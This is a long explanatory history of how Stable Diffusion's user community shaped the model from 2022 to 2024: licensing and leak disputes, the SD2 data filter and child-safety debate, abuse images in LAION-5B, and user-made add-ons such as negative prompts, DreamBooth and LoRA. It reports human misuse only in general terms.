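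The web UI's code had no licence throughout this period. Latent Space notes that questions about the missing licence went unanswered, and according to the log, users raised the problem again in November. Without a licence, other people have no general right under copyright law to reuse a program, even if they can read all of its code. Contributors to the face-swapping project that Widder and colleagues studied had treated their open-source licence as essential to the project's identity. AUTOMATIC1111's users seem to have cared more that the code was visible and that its author kept accepting improvements.

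### The NovelAI leak and the ban of AUTOMATIC1111

The web UI soon brought its author into conflict with Stability AI. NovelAI, a subscription service for generating stories and anime-style pictures, had built its image generator on Stable Diffusion. In early October 2022, somebody stole and leaked its code and models, and anime fans later merged the models into their own. AUTOMATIC1111 then added support for hypernetworks, which NovelAI used, and this let people run the leaked files in the web UI.

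According to the log, which draws on posts by users, Mostaque accused AUTOMATIC1111 of using stolen code. The programmer denied it. He said he had written the code himself from older, openly published research, and pointed out that the disputed function had been online since 21 December 2021. He also claimed NovelAI had copied code from him. Moderators of the Stable Diffusion Discord server asked him to remove hypernetwork support from the web UI because a NovelAI developer believed it must derive from the leak. He refused, and they banned him. On 13 October the web UI disappeared from the guide pinned to the top of r/StableDiffusion, the model's main Reddit forum.

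Mostaque explained the ban in his question-and-answer session. He praised the web UI for making the model accessible to many more people, but said that Stability AI had a strict policy against supporting stolen code. He said NovelAI had no commercial partnership with Stability AI and had been about to publish its improvements when the theft happened. He also said that he had approved the ban himself and took responsibility for it, that some of the messages behind the decision were private, and that the programmer could appeal.

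The two accounts are partly compatible. AUTOMATIC1111 could have written every line himself and still have added the feature because of the leak. The timing suggests that the leak prompted it, as does the log's record that on 11 October the web UI gained a setting that brought its pictures close to those from NovelAI's own service. But if the function had been public since 2021, the claim that only someone with the stolen code could have written it is weaker. Outsiders could not check the private messages that Mostaque mentioned.

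Stability AI appears to have backed down soon afterwards. Later that month, a participant in the Hugging Face discussion counted "the AUTOMATIC1111 drama/falsehood" among three "fairly major reversals" by the company. This is one annoyed user's summary, with no details of any apology or settlement.

The ban gave Stability AI no control over the web UI. Mostaque acknowledged that the company had left the code on GitHub, and told people who disagreed with its rules that they could form communities elsewhere. The web UI's author and contributors kept adding features through October, and by late November they were adapting it to run Stability AI's next model. Banning the author from the company's chat room gave users no reason to give up his program, because the company had no comparable interface for them to use at home.

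### Runway's release of version 1.5

Meanwhile, users were waiting for version 1.5. Mostaque called it only a modest improvement on 1.4 and said the developers wanted more time because of "edge cases of danger". He also said the company was taking over the model's code repository from the university researchers and had hired lawyers to help. According to Mostaque, US congresswoman Anna Eshoo had asked the government to treat the model as dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications.

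During the same session, someone asked what would stop Stability AI from closing its models once it had benefited from the community's work. Mostaque answered that its developers' contracts allowed them to release any model they worked on, and that the company could not legally stop them.

Later in October, Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face on its own. Stability AI asked the site to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face left it up but put a warning on the page, and julien-c asked both companies to explain themselves in public. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that the model continued the work that Esser and Rombach had published the year before, and that Runway had not breached anyone's rights. He thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew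 the request, and Hugging Face closed the discussion.

Users had argued over the question while they waited. Some accused Runway of trading on a name that Stability AI had made famous. Another quoted the model's licence, which lets people distribute modified versions, and concluded that nobody could steal any model based on Stable Diffusion, including NovelAI's. The licence supports Runway's case, since version 1.5 was a further-trained version of a model already under it. But the user's conclusion is too broad, because the quoted passages do not require a company to publish a modified version that it has kept private.

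Stability AI did not explain in the discussion why it dropped its takedown request. A participant familiar with such requests guessed that the company had misunderstood the licensing and feared bad publicity. A licensing misunderstanding would make this a disagreement among the model's creators, while fear of bad publicity would mean that users' anger affected the outcome. Turing Post's *Runway Chronicles* describes the dispute mainly as a falling-out between two companies. Valenzuela's statement did not mention pressure from users, although several users thanked Runway for keeping a promise that Stability AI had made. A year later, Stability AI said in *Celebrating one year(ish) of Stable Diffusion* that it had "co-released" the original model with researchers from LMU Munich and Runway.

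Users had much less say over the release of version 1.5 than they did over the web UI. They could write a new interface or remove a filter, but they could not have trained the model themselves. They got it because two companies disagreed and one of them had the files. Hugging Face also had more power than any user, since it could have disabled the page while the companies argued.

Users could still keep the version they had. One participant in the discussion predicted that many people would not upgrade if Stability AI put stronger restrictions into later versions. Runway eventually deleted its page for version 1.5, and the user ZXC172 put a copy back on Hugging Face as *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*.

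## How users rejected the filtered training data of Stable Diffusion 2, November 2022 to 2024

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in late November 2022, about a month after Runway published version 1.5. Users had easily removed the first model's safety checker. This time the company filtered adult images out of the training data, so the model was trained on little nudity and users had nothing to switch off. The company also replaced the text encoder, and the names of many artists and celebrities no longer had much effect in prompts. Many users considered the new model worse and kept using the old one.

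Users who rejected Stable Diffusion 2 gave up some improvements. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes a model that could produce pictures of 768 by 768 pixels, a second that enlarged them to 2048 by 2048 or more, and a third that could redraw a picture while keeping its depth and layout. According to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022), some users found the new version better at interpreting prompts and making coherent photographs.

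### Why artists' names stopped working

Greg Rutkowski paints fantasy scenes for games, and his name had become one of the most popular additions to prompts. Users added "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to get a dramatic, polished picture, much as they added "trending on artstation". The phrase no longer produced that look in version 2.0. One user asked, "What did you do to Greg", and many assumed that Stability AI had deleted his pictures from the training data, along with those of other living artists.

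Mostaque told The Verge that "there has been no specific filtering of artists here" and attributed the change to the new text encoder. Version 1 had used OpenAI's CLIP to turn prompts into numbers, while version 2 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on its own public data. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque told users that OpenAI's data had "loads of celebrities and artists" and LAION's did not.

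An encoder can have this effect because the denoising network receives the prompt only as numbers from the encoder. If a painter's name appeared in many of the captions used to train the encoder, the encoder gives it distinctive numbers, which the network can learn to connect with a style. A name that rarely appeared gets numbers that carry little information, so users may be unable to call up the painter's style by name even when the works are in the network's training data.

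The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* says instead that Stability AI removed modern artists' names from the picture labels but kept the pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* supports Mostaque's version, since it lists filters for pornography and for pictures with low beauty scores but none for artists. In both accounts the artworks stayed in the training data, so the common belief that Stability AI had removed them was wrong.

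The company may still have welcomed the result. Mostaque said it changed encoders because nobody outside OpenAI knew what data CLIP had learned from, whereas a public dataset would give Stability AI more control and might later allow artists to opt out. But Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, noted that Mostaque was reportedly less keen to discuss whether the company wanted to avoid lawsuits, which Meyer thought was a reasonable assumption. Rutkowski had told Forbes it was "terrifying" that a search for his name brought up more AI images than his own paintings. He had an obvious stake in how the tool worked, although he did not use it.

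Users disagreed about the loss. Most of the comments The Algorithmic Bridge found on Reddit were angry, but one reader of its article was glad the names were gone. The reader argued that the change would make the technology harder to attack over copyright, and that anyone who wanted a particular style could train the model on it, ideally with permission.

### How the filter removed ordinary pictures of people

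LAION had used an automatic classifier to give each picture in its collection a score, p_unsafe, which estimates the probability that the picture is unsuitable for work. The score runs from 0 to 1. A developer chooses a threshold, *t*, and trains only on pictures for which

p_unsafe < *t*

The first usable Stable Diffusion models were trained on a broad range of LAION's pictures, including those that a classifier had scored as likely to be harmful. For version 2.0, Stability AI set the threshold for excluding pictures at 0.1, described in its model card as "conservative". For version 2.1, released on 7 December 2022, it raised the threshold to 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. The 2.0 filter therefore excluded a picture with a score of 0.3, which meant it was rated more likely to be harmless than not, while the 2.1 filter allowed it.

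The strict rule was bound to remove many harmless pictures. If the scores were accurate probabilities, nine out of ten pictures scoring exactly 0.1 would be harmless, and the rule would discard all ten. That may be sensible when the aim is to keep out as much pornography as possible. Some harmless pictures were more likely than others to get a middling score. A portrait with bare shoulders or a photograph of a family on a beach shares skin, bodies and poses with pornography, while a photograph of a mountain has almost nothing in common with it. The rule therefore discarded a disproportionate number of harmless pictures of people.

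Stability AI described the same pattern in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The company said its new dataset had greatly improved pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users therefore had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The model card for 2.0 warns that the model may draw faces and people badly, but the card for 2.1 carries the same warning, so the warning is weak evidence of the filter's effect.

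The filter thus hurt many users who did not want to make pornography, as one participant in the October discussion about version 1.5 had feared. An illustrator who wanted a clothed figure with believable arms now had the same complaint as someone who wanted a nude, which probably made opposition to 2.0 much broader than it would have been over pornography alone.

### The argument about children

Mostaque defended the filter as a way to protect children. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote on Discord, adding that the company had to remove one or the other. He worried that a model trained on both could combine them, even if its training data contained no images of abuse. Image models are useful largely because they can combine subjects in this way, for example to produce a picture of an astronaut on a horse.

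Child-safety specialists later made the same argument. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child abuse, identifies two known ways a general model can become able to produce such material. It can learn from actual abuse images, or it can learn separately from adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children. Thorn recommends that developers avoid training one model on both adult sexual content and pictures of children.

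The argument is especially strong for open-weight models. A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge's article pointed out that Midjourney, a hosted rival, could train on nudity and then filter users' prompts. Stability AI could not filter prompts on other people's computers, so it had to filter the training data instead, which does more damage to image quality.

Users answered that the company was restricting artistic freedom. "An artist’s brush is not blocked from drawing anything," said a moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a Discord community for AI-generated NSFW images. Others accused Stability AI of joining OpenAI and Midjourney in censorship. These objections concern whether adults should be able to make nudes, not the combination that worried Mostaque. He said none of his critics had given a comprehensible reason for publishing a model that included that combination.

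But Mostaque's position also had a weakness, because he reassured users that they could fine-tune the new model on NSFW images, comparing it to a pizza base to which they could add their own toppings. Doing so would add sexual content to a model that could still draw children, recreating the combination he had called unacceptable. His policy did at least leave that step to users, so Stability AI was no longer giving everyone the combination by default. He also argued that adding material to a model is much easier than removing it, which is a good reason to start from the more restricted model.

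### What Stability AI conceded in version 2.1

"We listened to our users and adjusted the filters," Stability AI wrote when it released version 2.1, about two weeks after 2.0. The company said the new filter still removed adult content but was less aggressive and produced fewer false positives. It also promised better anatomy and hands, and said many old prompts worked again.

This is strong evidence that users influenced the model. They complained first, the company quickly made a specific change that it said was a response, and the two model cards record the old and new thresholds.

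The new threshold loosened the filter more than the company's announcement suggests. A picture with a score of 0.97 could now stay in the training data, even though 97 out of 100 such pictures would be adult images if the scores were accurate probabilities. The company's statement that the filter "still stripped out adult content" can be right only if the classifier gave most pornography a score of 0.98 or more. That is possible, since classifiers of this kind often give extreme scores to clear cases, but milder nudity would probably have passed.

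Stability AI made version 2.1 by training version 2.0 a little further on less filtered pictures, rather than training a new model from scratch. The smaller of the two main models had gone through 1.4 million training steps under the strict filter and received 220,000 more under the loose one, or about 14% of the total. For the larger model, the share was about 8%. Version 2.1 was therefore trained much less on the restored pictures than a new model would have been, although later training can have a large effect on what a model draws.

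Stability AI did not return to OpenAI's CLIP in version 2.1. The model therefore still processed artists' names with an encoder whose training data contained fewer of them, although the company said that 2.1 was much better at various art styles. The company also did not accept the principle that an open model should include pornography. Users got it to correct a filter that had damaged ordinary pictures, which it could do without giving up its argument about children.

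Some users adapted to the new model instead of complaining. Willison (2022) noted on 29 November that the Rutkowski trick had stopped working but that negative prompts, which tell the model what to leave out, worked "incredibly well". Stability AI then promoted negative prompts in its announcement of 2.1.

### Why users stayed with version 1.5

Users could reject version 2 because they still had version 1.5. In August 2024, almost two years after its release, version 1.5 was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with more than six million downloads in a month. The count is by the data scientist Jeff Allen and appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an essay by the AI safety specialists David Evan Harris and Dave Willner. Downloads don't measure the number of users, since one person or automated program can download the same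 model many times. But version 1.5 still ranked ahead of both releases of version 2, which Stability AI had intended as its replacement.

Models that other people built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also kept it in use. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, estimated in December 2023 that there were probably thousands of them. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), he said that people had been improving these models at many tasks, "but mostly at producing explicit content". This is his impression from studying abuse, and he may have seen more of the explicit models than of the rest.

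These figures show that users stayed with version 1, but not why. They stayed partly because of the kind of lock-in David described. Stability AI had trained version 2 from scratch with a different encoder, so adapters made for version 1 would not generally work with it, and users had to learn new prompts.

Lock-in explains why users stayed with version 1.5 better in 2024 than in November 2022, when that version was only a month old and users had built relatively little on it. The reported complaints then were about what version 2 could generate. Users probably preferred version 1.5's pictures first and then built add-ons for it, which gave later users another reason to choose it, much as in Arthur's model of lock-in.

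A dataset filter in a new release has much less effect when an unfiltered predecessor is free and nearly as good. Most users who disliked Stable Diffusion 2's filter did not need to train the missing material back in, because they could download a slightly older model that had never had a filter. One commenter on The Algorithmic Bridge's article thought only companies could afford such training.

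### Unstable Diffusion and Kickstarter

In December 2022, Unstable Diffusion tried to raise $25,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to train a better unfiltered model. According to *Kickstarter Boots AI-Generated Art Projects*, the campaign attracted $56,177 from 867 backers, an average of about $65 each.

The group planned to use 75 million pictures. GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter* quotes its breakdown: about 25 million anime and cosplay pictures, 25 million artworks from the portfolio sites ArtStation, DeviantArt and Behance, and 25 million photographs. It also intended to leave out all pictures of children, according to Kotaku Australia. In effect, the group agreed with Mostaque that a choice was necessary but took the option he had rejected.

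That plan would have fully answered his objection only if the group had trained a model from scratch. Unstable Diffusion had raised less than a tenth of what Mostaque said the original Stable Diffusion cost to train, so it would almost certainly have had to build on an existing model, and any existing Stable Diffusion model could already generate images of children.

Artists objected to the campaign for other reasons. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen accused Kickstarter of enabling "blatant theft" and of funding a tool that could create non-consensual pornography. Kickstarter suspended the project and cancelled the pledges. Its message to backers, which darjr posted in *Kickstarter Bans AI Art project*, includes the site's general grounds for suspension but not which of them applied.

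Kickstarter's *Our Current Thinking on the Use of AI-Generated Image Software*, published at the same time, explains its reasons more fully. The company said it had consulted its advisory council and read feedback from users, and that it had to be on the side of "creative work and the humans behind that work". It said it would consider whether an AI system's training data included artists' work without their consent, and whether a project put anyone at risk of harm. The statement doesn't name Unstable Diffusion, but critics had raised both concerns about it.

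Kickstarter also listened to its users, who wanted the opposite of what Unstable Diffusion's supporters wanted. The artists were a relevant social group in Pinch and Bijker's sense, and they influenced an image model they did not want to use. They could do this because training a large model costs money, and the hobbyists needed a company's help to raise it. The artists had no comparable way to stop someone from fine-tuning version 1.5 at home.

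### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The dataset lists more than five billion links with captions, and anyone who trains a model on it has to download the pictures separately. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined several methods, including comparison with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. An outside organisation legally permitted to examine such material then checked possible matches, so the Stanford team did not have to view or keep the pictures.

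The researchers found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Fewer than one link in a million led to a suspected image. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked. Thiel guessed that it was two to five times what they had found.

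According to the Stanford report, the presence of so few abuse images does not necessarily change a model's output drastically beyond what it can already produce by combining the concepts of children and sexual activity, although it probably has some effect. Repeated copies of the same picture were a particular problem because they could reinforce the likeness of a specific victim. This fits Mostaque's argument, since removing every known abuse image would still have left a model that had learned about both children and sexual activity.

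Stability AI's strict filter for version 2.0 would also have kept out most of the abuse images. Its limit was 0.1, and Thiel told Hendrix that most of the abuse images his team found scored above 0.9. Version 2.1 raised the limit to 0.98, which would have let through any that scored between 0.9 and 0.98. The users who asked for a looser filter had good reason to complain about lost portraits, and nobody had yet measured the abuse material in the dataset. But the looser filter may have let in some abuse images along with the harmless pictures it restored.

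The older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, did more harm. Thorn reported in 2024 that it was still the most popular base model among offenders, who mostly used versions trained further on adult pornography. Hobbyists and informal groups had made most of these versions, and presumably few of them intended this use. Thorn concluded that cleaning the original developers' training data would have had limited benefit unless the hobbyists had also cleaned theirs.

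The scale is hard to judge. In the offender communities that Thorn sampled, photorealistic AI-generated images made up about 1% of the abuse files shared, a figure that stayed roughly stable between its two analyses. But the proportion of AI-generated images that looked photorealistic rose from about 66% to 82.8%, which makes it harder for investigators to tell which pictures show a real child in danger. Thiel knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of schoolchildren.

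LAION withdrew its datasets as soon as the Stanford findings came out. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, after deleting more than 2,000 links with help from Stanford and anti-abuse organisations. Thiel praised the improvement but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". The cleaned dataset could help future developers, but it did not change the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that people were already using.

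Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face that same week. Harris had recently asked the company why the model was still available, and he and Willner said the removal seemed to be a response to their questions. But Runway called it a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The timing makes outside pressure plausible, but Runway never confirmed it. Stability AI, which had tried to stop Runway from publishing the model in 2022, stressed that it had neither released nor maintained the model.

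Removing Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face made it harder to find but did not stop its distribution. Copies remained on other sites, and a user later put one back on Hugging Face. Civitai continued to host the original and hundreds of models based on it. Its spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that the site did not know what data the model had been trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory had published such evidence in June 2023.

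## User-made add-ons that became standard features, 2022 to 2024

While users argued with Stability AI over Stable Diffusion 2, they also added controls that the original program lacked. Researchers at universities and large companies had invented most of the underlying methods, sometimes for a different purpose. Hobbyists chose the ones they found useful, made them run on home graphics cards and shared the results.

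| Add-on | What it does | Who devised it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | Names things to keep out of the picture | Unclear; it adapts a published sampling method |
| Textual inversion | Adds a new "word" for a subject or style | Tel Aviv University and Nvidia |
| DreamBooth | Trains the whole model on a few pictures of a subject | Google Research and Boston University |
| LoRA | Stores a fine-tune as a small file of changes | Microsoft, for language models |
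| ControlNet | Makes a picture follow a sketch, outline or pose | Stanford University |
| Safetensors | Stores weights in a file that cannot run code | Hugging Face |
| ComfyUI | Lets users build the image-making process from connected boxes | The programmer comfyanonymous |

### Negative prompts and weighted words

Negative prompts such as "blurry" or "too many fingers" adapt classifier-free guidance, a method by Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans that Stable Diffusion already used. At each step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the user's prompt (ε_c) and once with an empty prompt (ε_u). The program then exaggerates the difference between the two:

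ε = ε_u + β(ε_c − ε_u)

The number β sets how closely the picture must follow the prompt. To apply a negative prompt, the program replaces the empty prompt with the unwanted words, which Stable Diffusion Art's *How does negative prompt work?* describes as "hijacking" that half of the calculation. If ε_n is the estimate for the unwanted words and β is 7.5, the formula becomes

ε = 7.5ε_c − 6.5ε_n

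Each step therefore pushes the picture towards the prompt and, almost as strongly, away from the unwanted words. The feature added almost no waiting time for users because the network already had to make two estimates.

It is unclear who first filled the empty prompt with things to keep out of an image. AUTOMATIC1111's web UI offered the feature, and *negative prompt*, a Chinese copy of its documentation, shows a user removing grain, fog and the colour purple from a picture of a castle. The castle prompt also shows how users emphasised words by putting brackets around them, as in "(((bushes)))".

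Users already had stock lists of negative words, which describe what a picture should avoid, when Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out. According to Max Woolf (minimaxir, 2022), a Reddit user called Nerfgun3 had turned such a list into a single reusable word for version 1. Woolf made a similar word for version 2.0 and tested it, starting each set of pictures from the same random noise so that only the prompts differed. Popular additions to the ordinary prompt, such as "8K resolution", sometimes ruined the picture, while the negative prompts usually improved it. The negative prompts also removed the human teeth that Woolf had requested for a cartoon hedgehog.

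These were one person's opinions of a few pictures. Tests by the company AssemblyAI also suggest that the benefit depended on the model, since a negative prompt consistently helped version 2 but seemed to make version 1 follow its captions less well. Mostaque had said that version 2's training should make negative prompts more effective, so Stability AI deserves part of the credit for their sudden popularity.

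DreamStudio, Stability AI's website for generating images, did not support negative prompts when Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out. It gained them with version 2.1, according to Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion 2.1*. Stability AI introduced the feature by saying that "many people" had noticed how well negative prompts worked. This is good evidence of users' influence, because they had the feature first and the company acknowledged what they had found. DreamStudio users typed a number after each part of the prompt, with a minus sign for anything unwanted, rather than using the web UI's brackets.

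In *When and How do negative prompts take effect?*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented what they called the first comprehensive study of negative prompts, which they noted were already in widespread use. They found that a negative prompt takes effect with a delay. A version of the same work, *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024), warns that applying one too early can distort the structure of the picture, and recommends introducing it midway through denoising. By 2024, users had been applying negative prompts from the first step for about two years. SketchUp, a professional 3D design program used by architects, also added a negative-prompt box to its image generator.

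### Teaching the model a new subject

Prompts are of little use if the model has never learned the subject. Baio (2022), in *Invasive Diffusion*, found that Stable Diffusion could draw Mickey Mouse well but struggled with Garfield, and could not draw Baio at all. In August 2022, the month Stable Diffusion was released, two research groups published methods for adding new subjects.

The first of these add-ons was textual inversion. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) gave a model a new word without changing the model itself. A text encoder first looks up a list of numbers for each word in a prompt. Textual inversion searches for a list for the new word, S*, that lets the model reconstruct three to five sample pictures well from captions such as "A photo of S*". It minimises the same error as ordinary training but adjusts only that list. For Stable Diffusion 1,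 the list has 768 numbers and takes up about 3 kilobytes, so users could share a new word almost as easily as a prompt. By early November 2022, Baio counted more than 700 entries in the Concepts Library on Hugging Face. But according to Woolf, version 2's text encoder used lists of 1,024 numbers, so users had to train every word again.

Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, went further and trained the whole model. They also used three to five pictures, each with a caption such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string of letters with no strong meaning for the model. Training on one dog can make a model forget what other dogs look like. To prevent this, the method first has the original model draw about 1,000 ordinary dogs, and then trains the new model on both sets:

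error on the subject's pictures + λ × error on the ordinary pictures

λ sets how much the ordinary pictures count. Ruiz and colleagues compared DreamBooth with textual inversion on Stable Diffusion by asking people which results looked more like the subject. People chose DreamBooth 68% of the time and textual inversion 22%, and were undecided the rest of the time.

Google did not publish DreamBooth's code, because "malicious parties" might use its pictures to mislead people. According to Baio, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing division published a version for Stable Diffusion 11 days after the announcement. Other programmers then made it faster and reduced the memory it needed. In late October, Baio trained a model on 30 photographs of himself by following a YouTube tutorial. The training took about 20 minutes and cost about 40 cents in rented computing.

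Google's researchers invented DreamBooth, but hobbyists gained access to it without Google releasing the code. The company had described the method in enough detail for a skilled programmer to rebuild it, and Stability AI had published a model to use it on. Withholding the code delayed public use by less than two weeks.

### Hollie Mengert and artists' consent

DreamBooth also let users copy the styles of artists who were not famous enough for a base model to have learned them. Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, was one of the first to find this out. In autumn 2022, friends and fans sent her a Reddit post by a user called MysteryInc152, who had trained Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations and published the checkpoint for anyone to use. People typed "holliemengert artstyle" in their prompts to get the style.

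The post started an argument. In the most popular reply, a commenter asked how Mengert would feel now that thousands of people could copy her work almost exactly. Baio asked her, and also interviewed the model's maker, Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian engineering student in Canada.

Kalu wanted to make comic books, which would have taken him years to draw alone, but Stable Diffusion struggled to keep a consistent comic style. He had not known Mengert's work before. Another Reddit user had tried to train a model on it with poor results, and Kalu chose a better set of pictures and ran the training himself. The training took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2.

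Mengert said "it felt invasive that my name was on this tool" and that she would have refused permission. Clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned some of the pictures, so she could not have given permission for those anyway. She thought the model had copied only surface features of her work, such as colours and brush textures, and missed the expressive characters she considered most important.

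On Reddit, Kalu had written that there was "no argument based on morality" and that anyone using Stable Diffusion was already helping to destroy the existing industry. He told Baio that the training was probably legal, since nobody can copyright a style and the model does not store the original pictures. But when Baio asked whether artists should have any say, Kalu hesitated and conceded that this case was different because "it directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them".

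Baio's readers disagreed about whether it matters that the model stores no pictures. One argued that this does not matter, because Kalu could not have built the model without Mengert's work and therefore needed her permission. Another replied that human artists also learn from pictures they don't own. That comparison is weaker for Kalu's model than for a general one, because Kalu's was made to reproduce one living person's style for anyone who downloaded it.

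After Baio told him how Mengert felt, Kalu renamed the model "Illustration-Diffusion" and added that "Hollie is not affiliated with this". He said he had used her name because he did not want to hide whose work had influenced the model. Open-source hobbyists usually consider it polite to name a source, but the use of her name bothered Mengert most. Two days later, Kalu released another model, trained on 40 images by the comic artist James Daly III.

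The case therefore led to a change of name but not to a norm of asking for consent. When andybaio discussed the article on the social network Mastodon, one person complained that Kalu had merely removed the attribution. Renaming the model reduced the false impression that Mengert was involved, but it made it harder for her or anyone else to tell whose work Kalu had used. One maker's behaviour cannot establish what a whole community believed, and the popular reply on Reddit shows that many users were uneasy. People still published such models, and Baio noted that new ones appeared daily, including some based on Disney films and K-pop singers.

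### How LoRA made the files small

Each DreamBooth model was a complete checkpoint of several gigabytes, even if it added only one character. Hobbyists solved this problem with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues had developed at Microsoft for language models (*LoRA*, 2021).

Much of a neural network consists of large grids of numbers, or matrices. A layer that turns 768 numbers into 768 others has a matrix, W₀, with 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and learns a change to add to it, which it writes as the product of two thin matrices:

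W = W₀ + BA

The shorter side of each thin matrix is the rank, *r*. If the rank is 8, B has 768 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 768 columns. Each contains 6,144 numbers, so the file stores 12,288 numbers, about 2% of the 589,824 in the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank multiplied by the layer's total number of inputs and outputs.

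Multiplying B by A produces a full grid of 768 by 768 changes, but the rank limits which grids are possible. Every row is a multiple of the same row at rank 1, and a mixture of the same eight rows at rank 8. LoRA therefore works only if the change needed is much simpler than the model. Hu and colleagues guessed that this was often true, and found that a rank of one or two could be enough even for GPT-3, a language model whose layers are 12,288 numbers wide.

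Training starts with B set to zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. The program then adjusts only A and B, which saves memory because it does not have to store the data needed to update the other weights. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the size of each saved fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

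Simo Ryu, an independent researcher known online as cloneofsimo, adapted LoRA to Stable Diffusion. *Using LoRA to fine tune on illustration dataset*, which reproduces the introduction to his code, advertises an "insanely small" result of 1 to 6 megabytes that is "easy to share and download". *Introducing LoRA*, from Replicate, a company that rents out computing for AI models, reports that training took as little as 8 minutes, compared with about 20 for DreamBooth. In the company's experience, LoRA was better at styles but worse at faces, which looked slightly wrong. LoRA's success therefore did not depend on quality alone, because its small files and fast training gave hobbyists practical reasons to accept worse faces.

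Hugging Face added LoRA to Diffusers, its programming library for image models, in early 2023, within months of a user trying it on Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face's *LoRA Support in Diffusers* credits Microsoft with inventing LoRA and names that user, cloneofsimo (Ryu), as the first to try it on the model. Synced's February 2023 report, *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, also mentions Ryu.

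Hugging Face's instructions included a way to combine DreamBooth and LoRA, using DreamBooth's captions and LoRA's small files. The training could run on home graphics cards such as Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, or on free online services. This let Harry Wang finally try fine-tuning on an old 2080 Ti.

### Why users shared adapters and combined them

A hobbyist who wanted 100 styles for a 4.2-gigabyte base model would need 420 gigabytes to store them as complete checkpoints. Storing them as 5-megabyte LoRAs would take half a gigabyte, plus one copy of the base model. Small files also made it cheaper for websites to host thousands of contributions, most of which few people would download.

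Users who made LoRAs often accepted larger, less convenient files in the hope of capturing more detail. Wang noticed that LoRAs on Civitai were often 100 to 200 megabytes, compared with about 3 for Hugging Face's example, because their makers used ranks such as 128 instead of the default of 4. A rank 32 times higher needs 32 times as many numbers, which accounts for most of the difference. Even these larger files were a small fraction of the size of a checkpoint.

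LoRAs are also easy to combine because each one is something to add to the original weights. With two of them, and a strength *s* for each, the calculation is

W = W₀ + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

A user can combine two LoRA files, such as one for a character and one for a watercolour style. Setting a file's strength to 0.5 weakens its effect, and setting it to zero removes it. The files' changes can always be added together, but the picture may not be good, because the files were trained separately and change the same weights. Replicate described combining concepts as experimental when it introduced LoRA support.

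Adding many LoRAs originally slowed the web UI down. *Seed breaking changes*, a page of its documentation, describes a later method that combines the weights once and then generates pictures at normal speed. Hugging Face's library later added a similar function, according to NewReleases' *pypi diffusers 0.21.0*. That release could also read almost all existing LoRA formats for SDXL, Stability AI's 2023 successor to its earlier models.

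Before Hugging Face's library accepted LoRAs from communities such as Civitai, users had to find their own ways to load them. In February 2023, haofanwang's *Lora for Diffusers* offered short pieces of code for doing this. An official library that starts accepting other people's file formats probably does so because its users already have many files they want to keep. Accepting these formats is a clearer sign of community influence than adopting LoRA itself, since the library could have supported only files made with its own scripts.

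LoRA has remained a standard method. Hugging Face's documentation page *LoRA* calls the technique popular and notes that its small files are easier to store and share. According to Hugging Face, newer functions in its diffusers library let a program swap adapters while the model stays loaded. The library also continued to add new open models in 2025. One release that year added the video model Wan 2.2, the image models Qwen-Image and Flux Kontext, and new training scripts, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of diffusers*.

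Researchers have also built on users' work. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues developed LyCORIS, an open-source library of LoRA variants for Stable Diffusion, and presented it at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) treats the growing number of public LoRAs on Civitai and Hugging Face as a rich resource for adapting models quickly.

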